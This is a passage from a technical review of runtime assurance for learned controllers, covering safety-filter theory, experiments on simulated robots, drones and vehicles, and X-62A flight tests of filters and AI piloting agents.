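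In general, let J be the best expected return with no safety rule, J_safe the best return of any controller that never breaks a limit, and J_filter the best return under a particular filter. Then

$$J - J_{\text{filter}} = \underbrace{(J - J_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{price of the rule}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{safe}} - J_{\text{filter}})}_{\text{price of caution}}$$

Engineers can't reduce the performance lost to the safety limits without changing those limits, but they can reduce the loss caused by a conservative envelope by finding a larger verified one. The loss from the limits also depends on what the reward counts. If the reward already subtracts a thousand points for a crash, the unsafe action was never worth the 10 points it would otherwise earn, and enforcing the limits may not reduce performance at all.

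Experiments rarely separate the performance lost because safety requires it from the performance lost unnecessarily. For example, the learned camera filters described earlier sharply reduced the number of goals reached per run, but the results don't show how many of the lost goals a safe car could have reached.

### Training under a perfect filter

Researchers have often assumed that a filter also hinders learning, because the learner never finds out what the blocked actions would have earned. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter has no such effect in the long run. Their definition starts from the viability kernel, Ω*, the largest set of states from which some controller can respect the limits forever. An action is safe in state s if every state that might follow it lies in Ω*. Writing A_safe(s)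 for these actions, a perfect filter φ turns each proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a) such that

$$\varphi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \varphi(s,a)=a\ \text{ whenever } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

It replaces every unsafe action and no others. In the example, it lets through the actions worth 5 and 8 and replaces the unsafe one with either of them.

The learner treats the filter as part of its environment. It proposes an action, the system executes the filtered version, and the learner receives the reward for what the system did. The theorem has three parts:

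- The system never leaves Ω* during training, whatever the learning algorithm proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed dynamics, bounded rewards and discounting also converges with the filter in place.
- If the trained policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then the same policy run through the same filter comes within ε of J_safe.

The proof of the last part compares a learner that proposes anything and has the filter correct it with one that may choose only safe actions. If V is an estimate of the future return from each state, the best each can do from state s is

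$$\max_{a\in A}\Big[r\big(s,\varphi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big] = \max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big]$$

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. The two sides are equal because the filter outputs only safe actions, and it outputs each safe action when the learner proposes it. In the example, the filtered learner can earn 5, 8, or whatever the replacement for the unsafe action is worth, so its best is 8. Each side of the equation is also a rule for updating V. Because γ is below 1, repeated updating brings any two estimates together, so each rule leads to a single final answer. The two rules are identical, so the answers are too.

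A perfect filter by definition loses no return to caution, and the theorem adds that a learner trained under it eventually reaches the best return the safety rule allows. That return is 8, compared with 10 without the rule. The same argument extends to a cautious filter that leaves its permitted actions unchanged. If its smaller set of permitted actions replaces A_safe, the learner eventually reaches the best return available within that set, which is 5.

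The theorem's assumptions exclude most of the practical difficulties. A perfect filter requires exact knowledge of the current state and the viability kernel, which grid methods can compute only up to about five dimensions. Training must start inside the kernel. The dynamics, rewards and filter must stay fixed, so the theorem does not cover brakes that wear. The learning algorithm must also explore enough for its convergence proof to hold. Oh and colleagues leave open how long convergence takes.

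### Tests with approximate filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In the first, a small car drove to a goal among four pillars, and in the second, it drove as fast as possible around a circle inside a square wall. The car's observations had 72 dimensions in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a grid, so the team trained one neural network as the backup controller and another to estimate how safe each state was.

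One of their filters relied on that estimate. The other used the backup-set method, simulating up to 100 steps of the backup after the proposed action to check that the car could stop. A stopped car is safe in these tasks, so errors in the networks could make this filter too cautious but not unsafe.

The two comparison methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and constrained policy optimization (CPO), had no filter. SAC, a standard learning algorithm, ended each run at the first violation. CPO limits the expected penalty for violations. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The filter that simulated the backup had no violations in either task. The filter that relied on the estimate had some violations, but fewer than SAC or CPO.

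The filtered learners' final returns were as high as those of the unfiltered learners, or higher. On the goal task, CPO was well behind at 100,000 steps but caught up with longer training. On the circle task, the learner whose filter simulated the backup did clearly better than every other learner, including CPO trained to convergence.

The likely reason is that driving faster around the circle brings more collisions with the wall, and a collision ended the run for SAC. The filter kept the car driving, so the learner gathered more useful experience. Because crashes ended its runs, SAC was also already losing reward when it crashed. The experiment is good evidence that caution can reduce performance only slightly, but it has no controller that could crash without losing reward, so it can't measure how much the rule itself reduces performance. Preparing the filter also required training the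 backup for two million steps, at least 13 times as long as the task policies, although one filter can serve any number of tasks on the same robot with the same limits.

### A backup that makes the filter too cautious

Even an exactly computed envelope can be too small if the backup is poor. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three states: home, away and crashed. At home, the backup stays put and the primary controller moves away. In the away state, the primary would return home, but the backup would crash. The backup's envelope therefore contains only the home state, so a standard filter never lets the primary act, even though the primary alone would move between home and away safely forever. If each step under the primary earns one point and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the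 standard filter earns nothing and the primary alone earns 100.

A perfect filter would allow the trip because a safe move home exists, but it would have to be able to make that move itself. A filter that can only switch between these two controllers would have to rely on the primary to come home, so its guarantee would lapse whenever developers retrained the primary. Some of the performance lost to caution therefore comes from treating the primary as a black box.

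Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning to search for the best override rule. At each step the learner chooses which controller acts, and it might earn a point whenever it chooses the primary. To enforce safety, they replace the reward in every unsafe state with a penalty:

$$p = -\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

where r_max is the largest reward for one step and n is the number of states. They prove that if the best rule under this penalty has a value of zero or more, it is safe and also the best of all safe rules. If the value is negative, no safe rule exists. The proof rests on the fact that a fixed rule in a deterministic system either reaches an unsafe state within n steps or repeats a loop and never does. Even after n steps of discounting, the penalty is as large as r_max/(1 − γ), the most that the system could earn over all time.

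Real systems have too many states for this formula. With γ at 0.995, the value Miller and colleagues used in their experiments, a system with 10,000 states would need a penalty about 10²⁴ times the largest reward. They used the length of a run in place of n, which gives a penalty of about 1,500 for a run of 400 steps. Training also only approximates the best rule, so the evidence that their learned rules are safe comes from tests.

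In the tests, simulated vehicles followed a leader. The alternative was a reachability rule, which computes the states the primary might reach over a short horizon and switches to the backup if any is unsafe. The table gives the share of time the primary was in control, averaged over 100 randomized runs.

| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
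| Vehicle in a plane | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| Vehicle in a plane, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among buildings | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers, with an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither rule broke a limit in these runs, although 100 failure-free runs show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. In a separate cruise-control test, the reachability rule let the follower get too close. The learned rule kept the primary in control for less time in two scenarios, and Miller and colleagues conclude that training had found a safe rule for those scenarios but not the best one.

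The share of time under the primary is also a doubtful measure of performance, because a filter may intervene constantly without reducing performance. In another version of the cruise-control test, the learner was rewarded for holding position behind the leader instead of for using the primary. The resulting rule used the primary only 5.6% of the time and followed the leader slightly more closely. The primary in that scenario could only accelerate or brake at full power, and the backup was better at the job.

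A single needless intervention can end a mission. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a drone whose backup cut the motors and opened a parachute. Without a filter, the wind blew the drone out of its permitted airspace in about a quarter of flights. Their learner lost 1 point for leaving the airspace and α points for opening the parachute. It should therefore open the parachute roughly when the chance of leaving would otherwise exceed α, so the choice of α sets how many missions the designer will sacrifice to prevent one escape.

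A simpler rule opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary. Across the range of settings, the learned rule kept the drone inside more often for the same rate of parachute openings. It used speed and wind as well as distance, so it could distinguish a drone heading for the boundary from one flying alongside it. Lazarus and colleagues limited the rule to a weighted sum of nine quantities so that others could verify it. The learned rule still lets the drone cross the boundary sometimes in exchange for fewer openings, which an evaluator who wants a firm limit could not allow.

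### Chattering

In the theorem, the learner adapts to the filter. A controller built without the filter can't adapt to it, and may keep proposing actions that the filter blocks. It would propose the action worth 10 every time. If the filter's replacement is worth 5, the system earns 5, even though the filter would have allowed the action worth 8.

Near a limit, the system often chatters, meaning it oscillates as the controller repeatedly drives it toward the limit and the filter pushes it back. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, measured this on a small quadrotor. The controller's target path swung 1.5 metres to either side, but the filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 metres. With a standard predictive filter, which makes the smallest possible change to the next command, the drone oscillated by an average of 16.3 centimetres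 near the boundary.

Chattering also appeared in simulations with a very accurate model, so model error doesn't explain it. The standard filter considers only its next correction, so it lets the drone get very close to the limit and then has to correct hard. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made the filter simulate the controller's next M proposals and minimize the weighted sum of all the corrections:

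$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j\,\lVert u_p(x_j)-u_j\rVert^2$$

Here u_p(x_j) is the command that the controller would propose j steps ahead, u_j is the filter's planned command, and w_j is a weight that shrinks for later steps. With M at 10, the oscillation fell to 3.6 centimetres. The filter changed 194 of 497 commands instead of 76, but the changes were gentler and the largest was about a third smaller.

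Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee, because rapid changes of command may take a machine outside the conditions in which engineers measured its behaviour, where the error bound in the proof may not hold. Looking further ahead made the computation take about 60% longer in simulation. It also requires a copy of the controller that the filter can run in advance, which is impossible if the controller is a human pilot. A poor forecast of the controller's proposals would not make the drone unsafe, because every plan must still satisfy the original constraints.

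### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in control after a takeover until someone re-enabled the primary. Without that intervention, a rover whose backup only brakes would never reach its destination. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues includes rules for returning control to the neural network, which it retrains while the backup is in control.

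When Phan and colleagues' rover is travelling at full speed, its backup takes over if the nearest obstacle would be less than 41 centimetres away. The backup stops the rover, turns it to a safe heading and drives on, then hands back control once every obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away. The gap between the two distances prevents an immediate second takeover. For two other systems, Phan and colleagues simulated the network for ten steps and returned control to it if it triggered no override in the simulation.

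While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing actions, which the rover doesn't carry out. A simulator predicts where each one would have led, and the learning algorithm penalizes those the backup could not have recovered from. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and in those runs it drove for about 16 seconds on average.

Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the filter from 1,000 starting points. Retraining raised the number of runs that reached the target from 865 to 970 and cut the number in which the network proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8. The retraining took about 71,000 updates. Three million more steps of ordinary training instead raised the number of successes only from 865 to 879, probably because they included few of the situations in which the network went wrong.

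The artificial pancreas, a controller for the insulin pump of a simulated diabetes patient, has a much weaker backup. Nothing can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, so the backup can only switch the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the controller's network, and it took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it took none, and its average return was 2.9 times as high. Most of that increase came from longer runs, because a run ended at the first unrecoverable action. The return per time step rose by about a quarter.

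### Learners that come to depend on the filter

A learner trained under a filter may end up relying on it to correct unsafe proposals, and the optimality theorem does not rule this out. If the filter replaces the unsafe action with the safe one, worth 8, the learner receives 8 whichever action it proposes, so training does not favor the safe proposal.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 agents, with and without filters, to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They trained each of the 88 combinations of task, filter, algorithm and training method with ten random seeds. They then tested each finished agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

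Agents trained with a runtime assurance filter sometimes become dependent on it. In one group trained for two-dimensional docking, agents succeeded in 92% of tests with the filter and 34% without it. Comparable agents trained on the pendulum succeeded every time with or without it. Within a group, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed.

Agents can also depend on a filter even if they succeed almost as often without it. Another group of two-dimensional docking agents, trained with a filter that used an explicit formula for the envelope, docked in 85% of tests with the filter and 83% without it. The filter intervened on 242 of the 349 steps in an average run, and without it the agents broke the speed limits on 155 of 230 steps. When Hamilton and colleagues deducted a little reward for each intervention during training, interventions fell to about one per run, and the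 agents docked slightly more often.

Under a perfect filter this penalty should not reduce performance, because the learner can avoid it by proposing the safe action itself. But the penalty doesn't always prevent dependence on the filter. Under the filter that had produced the drop from 92% to 34%, agents trained with the penalty still fell from 73% to 46%. Training on the filter's replacement commands was much worse, as it had been in the pendulum experiment of Phan and colleagues. With the explicit filter, agents trained this way by one of the two algorithms never docked in the two-dimensional task.

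Hamilton and colleagues found that the most reliable method overall was to train without a filter and penalize violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real spacecraft. When they tried to reproduce published results on safe learning, almost all the reported improvements disappeared once the methods being compared had equally difficult starting conditions and equally careful tuning. That is a reason for caution about any single comparison in this field.

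A more recent ablation found better performance with the filter. The controllers in *Learning When to Act* (2026) choose commands and how long to wait between them, and longer waits are better because they save communication. Without the filter and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. The experiment removed both together, so it can't show which of them helped.

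If the primary learns to depend on the filter, the filter has to be more reliable, even if it is always on. The earlier allowance of one filter failure in 100,000 emergencies assumed that the primary rarely gets into trouble. If the primary instead needs rescuing once an hour, the filter can be allowed to fail only once in a billion emergencies. An evaluator could no longer establish that by testing and would have to rely almost entirely on the proof and its assumptions.

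### Whether behaviour inside the envelope becomes foreseeable

A filter makes behaviour more predictable only by ruling actions out. An evaluator can name the action in advance if the filter permits just one in a given state, but knows little more than the limits if it permits thousands. A more permissive filter therefore tends to improve performance and make behaviour harder to predict. Tightening the filter does help an evaluator predict what the machine will do, but it sacrifices a lot of performance for that benefit.

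Another approach is to train the policy itself to be predictable. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, do this by penalizing uncertainty about the next state. If P(x, y) is the probability that the system moves from state x to state y under the policy, the uncertainty at x is

$$\ell(x) = -\sum_y P(x,y)\log P(x,y)$$

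With logarithms to base 2, a robot that turns left or right with equal probability has an uncertainty of 1 bit at that junction. If it turns left 90% of the time, the figure is 0.47 bits, and if it always turns left, it is zero. The entropy rate, h̄, is the average of this uncertainty over a long run. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] - k\,\bar h$$

where k sets how much reward the designer will give up for predictability. A policy with a return of 10 and an entropy rate of 1 bit loses to one with a return of 9 and an entropy rate of zero as soon as k exceeds 1.

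Jarne Ornia and colleagues report much more predictable behaviour with near-optimal rewards in several robotics and driving tasks. The formula also ensures that the best policy under the penalty loses at most k times the reduction in entropy rate in reward, because otherwise the original policy would have scored higher.

However, a low entropy rate does not make behaviour foreseeable, for the same reason that repeatability doesn't. A frozen, deterministic network in a deterministic environment has an entropy rate of zero, however intricate its behaviour. The training method also uses a substitute for the entropy rate that measures only the uncertainty left after the policy chooses an action. In a deterministic environment, this substitute is zero for every policy, so the penalty has no effect. In a noisy environment, the penalty steers the policy towards places where outcomes are more certain,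 which might keep a car away from erratic traffic.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also discuss two related methods from 2021. Berseth and colleagues penalize an agent for entering states it seldom visits, which favours familiar places but not necessarily a predictable order. For example, a robot that alternates between two rooms spends half its time in each, yet its next move is certain. Eysenbach and colleagues limit how much information the policy may use, which leads to simpler policies. This seems closer to what an evaluator needs, since a policy that uses only a few facts about its situation should be easier to describe in advance. Ordinary training can make a policy less predictable. SAC, which Oh and colleagues used for their filtered learners, rewards an agent for choosing actions more randomly, to encourage exploration.

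A designer could combine a filter with any of these penalties. The limits would still hold, but any reward lost to predictability would add to the reward lost to the rule and to caution.

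## Flight tests

Flight tests can show how much the differences between a real aircraft and its mathematical model matter. Much of the public evidence comes from one aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 with added computers that let experimental software fly it. It belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In some tests an automatic filter supervised a human pilot, and in others a human pilot supervised a learned controller. There is much less evidence about learned controllers supervised by an automatic filter, the arrangement that runtime assurance is supposed to make acceptable.

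### A pilot told to break the limits

Singletary and colleagues' filter, Guardrails, combines the blending rule with the level 180-degree backup turn described earlier. They tested it in 14 scenarios over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 and published the results in March 2026. An earlier version had stopped a small drone flying at more than 100 kilometres an hour before it reached a virtual wall.

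In the first kind of test, the filter had to keep the load factor between 0.2 and 4 g. The load factor is the force that presses the pilot into the seat, as a multiple of normal weight. The pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand far more than 4 g, and the filter cut the command to 4. It had no envelope for this limit, because in its model of the aircraft none was needed. The model assumed that the actual load factor N follows the commanded value u with a simple lag:

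$$\dot N = \frac{u-N}{\tau}$$

where τ sets how quickly the aircraft responds. N changes more and more slowly as it approaches u, so it can never pass it. In flight it did pass it, by a fraction of a g, because the real aircraft's response is more complicated. This was hardly dangerous in an aircraft type whose ground-collision system pulls 5 g, and Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes. By the strict definition used in the proofs, though, the system broke a limit. They suggest cutting commands at a slightly lower value, or using a better model and treating the load factor as part of the state.

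The altitude tests used a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling, and then tried to descend through the floor. The aircraft crossed neither limit. When the pilot turned away from a limit, the filter quickly returned full control.

While the pilot kept pushing, however, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down, because the blending rule changed the backup's share of the command as the margin changed. Suppose the pilot asks for 0.5 g near the floor and the backup asks for 2 g. If the backup has 10% of the command, the aircraft gets 0.65 g and its nose drops further. If it has 60%, the aircraft gets 1.4 g and pulls up. The margin then grows, the backup's share falls, and the pilot's push lowers the nose again. A stronger backup would have reduced the oscillation, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot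 to keep some control near the limits, and in the altitude test the pilot never lost it completely. They also found that the filter began to act relatively far from the floor, restricting the pilot earlier than necessary.

The position limit was a geofence, a virtual boundary that the aircraft must not cross. The pilot flew straight at it, and the filter banked the aircraft until it was flying alongside the boundary. For about the next 25 seconds, the pilot tried to roll towards the geofence, and the filter let through very little of the command.

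Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot descended from 22,000 feet towards the fence and the floor together. The filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. The pilot then turned away, regained control, and turned hard back towards the fence with the nose down. As the aircraft reached the floor, the pilot pulled up sharply, and the filter allowed the pull but held the command to 4 g. The longest test lasted ten minutes, and the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed above the floor and inside the fence throughout, though the load factor again overshot slightly.

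In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The filter had no limit on speed, and its model did not include how speed changes. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Without them, a filter could keep the aircraft within every specified limit and still let it slow towards a stall.

A person was the primary controller in all these tests. The flights therefore provide very little evidence about learned controllers, though they are good evidence for the envelope and the backup turn. The safety proof allows almost any commands, but the tests covered only those this pilot gave. People move a stick a few times a second at most, while a network could reverse its command on every control cycle, and training might find sequences of commands that exploit the overshoot.

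### Learned agents in the same aircraft

By then, learned agents had flown the X-62A in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how four developers loaded their software into the aircraft in December 2022 and flew it against simulated opponents. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights that month, shared by ACE and the laboratory's own programme for longer-range combat. In September 2023 the agents flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air.

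Several safeguards applied, starting with training. Agents had beaten human pilots five times out of five in simulation, but according to Defense News they had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the developers added structural limits before the live flights. Rules for stopping an engagement also applied. Shield AI, one of the four developers, gives a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet in *Autonomy for the World*.

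The X-62A also has automatic "safety trips". *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists quantities that such a system may monitor, including angle of attack, load factor, airspeed, roll rate and the positions of the control surfaces. If a monitored quantity passes its limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, restores ordinary F-16 handling and gives control to a safety pilot. The limits are tighter than the aircraft's own, which leaves the pilot room to recover. According to AFRL, the trips let engineers revise an agent and fly it again within hours.

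This is runtime assurance by full switching, with a human pilot as the backup controller. It has no envelope in the mathematical sense because nobody can prove which states a pilot will recover from.

The safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights, according to an Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). It also reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, a pilot who saw the agent turn the wrong way at 2,000 feet would have had about 0.6 seconds before the jets reached the 1,000-foot limit. A safety pilot therefore has to judge the geometry of a pass well in advance, and is a weak safeguard against a sudden change at close range.

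Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) cites a DARPA video for the claim that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Shield AI describes the goal as "near-zero safety violations". Breaking Defense, Shield AI and the Air Force don't report how many automatic trips occurred or how often the aircraft came close to the limits. Those counts would be more informative than the pilots' decisions not to intervene.

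The accounts also disagree about the number of flights. Kohler gives 21 "in total", and Defense News dates those 21 from December 2022 to September 2023, so they would include at least some of the dogfights, but Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfight phase. The first reading seems more likely because it fits the Air Force's wording, but none of the three says how many flights were dogfights.

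The flights revealed faults that simulation had missed. Pilots told Shield AI that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance. The engineers built the rule into training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. In debriefings, the engineers also asked whether pilots could anticipate the agent's decisions, which a filter does little to make more predictable. Shield AI does not report the pilots' answers.

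In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A for about an hour while an agent flew it against a crewed jet at up to 5 g. Task & Purpose reported that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. The flight shows how much confidence the programme had gained, but one more uneventful hour adds almost no evidence about safety.

### What testers wanted settled before take-off

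Hobbs, Heiner and their colleagues described the X-62A's safety trips as part of a plan for a different, hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft, either the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet, into formation beside a crewed leader. A filter based on control barrier functions would prevent collisions and enforce a geofence. The safety trips would back up the filter, and a safety pilot would back up both.

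They looked for hazards by diagramming every person and device that sends or receives a signal. For each signal, they asked what would happen if it came in the wrong situation, did not come at all, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or too briefly. For example, if the leader's position report is wrong, the filter keeps the wingman away from the reported position instead of the actual one. They therefore required both aircraft to check the values for plausibility, the leader to mark bad ones as invalid, and the wingman to have a contingency plan for when its estimate of the leader's position becomes too uncertain.

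Much of the analysis turns assumptions of the safety proofs into tasks for the crew. The proofs assume that the system starts inside the envelope, so before anyone switches on the network, something has to check that the wingman is far enough from the leader and the fence for the filter to succeed. The crew may also need to set a new fence during the flight as conditions on the range change. Moving the fence suddenly could leave the aircraft outside its envelope, so Hobbs and colleagues allow the change only while the safety pilot is flying.

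The layers could also interfere with one another. If the filter pulled harder than the safety trips allow to avoid a collision, the trips would disconnect it partway through the maneuver and leave the pilot to avoid the collision. The filter must therefore stay within the trips' limits. It was still unclear how much extra margin the filter needs, what rates of missed dangers and needless interventions are acceptable, how often it has to run, and how much noise and delay it has to tolerate.

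The designers left some rules to the network and the pilot. Within 500 feet, for instance, the wingman should stay at or below the leader's altitude so that the safety pilot can see the other aircraft. It should also stay 50 feet away from the path the leader has flown in the last minute, where the air is turbulent. Breaking such a rule briefly may be harmless, but the risk grows with time. The designers would use these rules in training, but the filter would not enforce them, and the plan requires that the pilot know this.

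The tests would build up gradually. At first, the leader could be simulated so that a mistake would not make two real aircraft collide. A scripted controller would test the filter before the network did. The plan also called for flying networks trained with and without the filter. This comparison is useful because learners in simulation sometimes come to depend on the filter. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) later addressed how to argue for such a system under the US military's airworthiness criteria.

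### A neural controller in simulation

Some of the same researchers tested a similar filter in simulation in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024). Their first filter, which used a simple model of the aircraft's motion, failed because it commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop in mid-air when flying towards a geofence.

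The cause was the choice of margin. As with the braking car, distance alone won't do as a margin, so designers often use a second one that includes its rate of change:

$$h_e = \dot h + \alpha(h)$$

Accelerating or pitching changes the aircraft's velocity, and so changes h_e immediately. Rolling only tilts the wings, and the turn follows afterwards, so the roll command never appeared in the filter's calculation, even though an aircraft has to roll to turn. The filter kept the model aircraft on the correct side of the fence, but no real fixed-wing aircraft could have flown the commands it produced.

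Molnar and colleagues corrected this by adding the turn rate to the margin:

$$h_b = h_e - \frac{(R_s-R)^2}{2\mu}$$

R is the present turn rate, R_s is the turn rate that the first margin requires, and μ is a positive constant. Turning too slowly now reduces the margin, and the filter rolls the aircraft to restore it. Since h_b is never larger than h_e, keeping h_b above zero is enough for safety. With this filter, the model aircraft avoided another aircraft and then turned to fly along two fences.

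The researchers then tested the filter in a detailed simulation of the X-62A, built from flight data. The primary controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. When they put the simulated aircraft on course towards another aircraft, the filter changed the network's commands enough to avoid a collision. They did not test geofences in this simulation.

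The result is encouraging because the filter worked on a more realistic aircraft while still using the simple model. But the simulation also stopped whenever the aircraft exceeded limits that the filter did not enforce, such as those on angle of attack and load factor. Molnar and colleagues adjusted the filter until the aircraft stayed within these limits too, so that part of the success came from tuning, not from the theorem. The network also only had to fly straight and level, which is a much gentler test than using an agent trained to win dogfights.

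### The X-62A and other F-16s in 2026

More recent flights have given learned agents harder tasks. BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* reports that an agent trained by reinforcement learning practised evading missiles in the X-62A. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets, but this agent steered towards a real T-38 jet using live data from an infrared sensor, which includes the errors that most of the proofs leave out.

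A second series that month, called HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more directly relevant to runtime assurance. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that engineers installed an outside company's autonomous agent and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by operators. The U.S. Air Force calls these "enhanced safety rules", but its announcement does not explain how they work, how often they intervened or whether the aircraft stayed within the limits.

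DARPA and the Air Force have also moved testing beyond the one special aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent, a successor to the dogfighting agents, was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, converted under the VENOM programme, with a human supervising as a safeguard.

### A network that steers by camera

Engineers at Collins Aerospace used an automatic filter to constrain a learned controller that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the design, which addressed a challenge problem set by Boeing within a DARPA programme. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the controller steers based on that estimate. The filter has to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily, because stopping on a runway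 can be dangerous.

Three conventional monitors make their own estimates of the distance from the centreline:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements over time. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate that the other two last gave. It is the last resort.

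The order makes sense because adding up measurements also adds up their errors. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration becomes an 18-metre error in position after a minute.

A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The manager uses the aircraft's braking performance to predict where the aircraft would stop, much as the rover's filter did. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, and the system uses it to decide when to resume after slowing or stopping. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager automatically from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs match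 those specifications.

To test the filter, Cofer's team deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, when the light was different, and trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In the examples Cofer shows, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. He does not say how many runs the team made, and the demonstration appears to have taken place in a simulator, so it shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

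The design depends on monitors that are simpler to verify than the network, and Cofer himself asks whether engineers can always build them. Taxiing is a favourable case because GPS can locate a runway without images. The vision monitor is less independent of the network, since glare or fog on the camera would affect both. The network may still be needed even if conventional programs can find the centreline, because a monitor can be too coarse to steer by but good enough to detect when the aircraft is about to leave the pavement.

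### What a few scripted flights can show

Flight tests are best at finding errors in assumptions. A single overshoot showed that the Guardrails model of load factor was wrong, and designers can use the size of the overshoot to decide how much margin to add. Flights also reveal problems that no one had written down as limits, such as the loss of speed or an agent closing in uncomfortably.

Flight tests are much worse at showing that failures are rare. If the 14 Guardrails scenarios had been random trials with no failures, they would show with 95% confidence only that the filter fails in fewer than about 19% of such scenarios. For 21 flights without a failure, the figure is about 13%. Even these figures are too optimistic, because the testers chose the scenarios and scripted the pilot's part, so they are not a random sample of what an aircraft meets in service. The learned agents also changed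 throughout the 21 ACE flights. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over that period, so most flights tested a different program from the one before.

A safe flight is also evidence only about the components that had to work. The agents in the ACE dogfights never needed rescuing, so those flights tested the agents but not whether their backup, the safety pilots, could have recovered from a sudden error. The Guardrails flights tested the backup hard because the pilot kept trying to break the limits.

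An evaluator who has to approve a learned pilot would want a flight test that combines a network that drives the aircraft toward its limits with an automatic filter that has to stop it. The tests of badly trained taxiing networks came close to this on the ground. In the air, testers could reward an agent during training for crossing a geofence or altitude floor, set with plenty of empty airspace beyond it, and record how far the agent gets.

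## Tests on robots and road vehicles

Researchers can run many more trials on robots than on a fighter jet because a crashed drone or a dented robot arm costs little, and simulated cars are cheaper still. These tests also cover limits that are harder to specify. A box-shaped geofence takes six numbers, one for each side, but in traffic the boundary of the safe region moves with the other cars. A filter that keeps a household robot from knocking over a glass must first detect the glass.

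### Quadrotors inside a geofence

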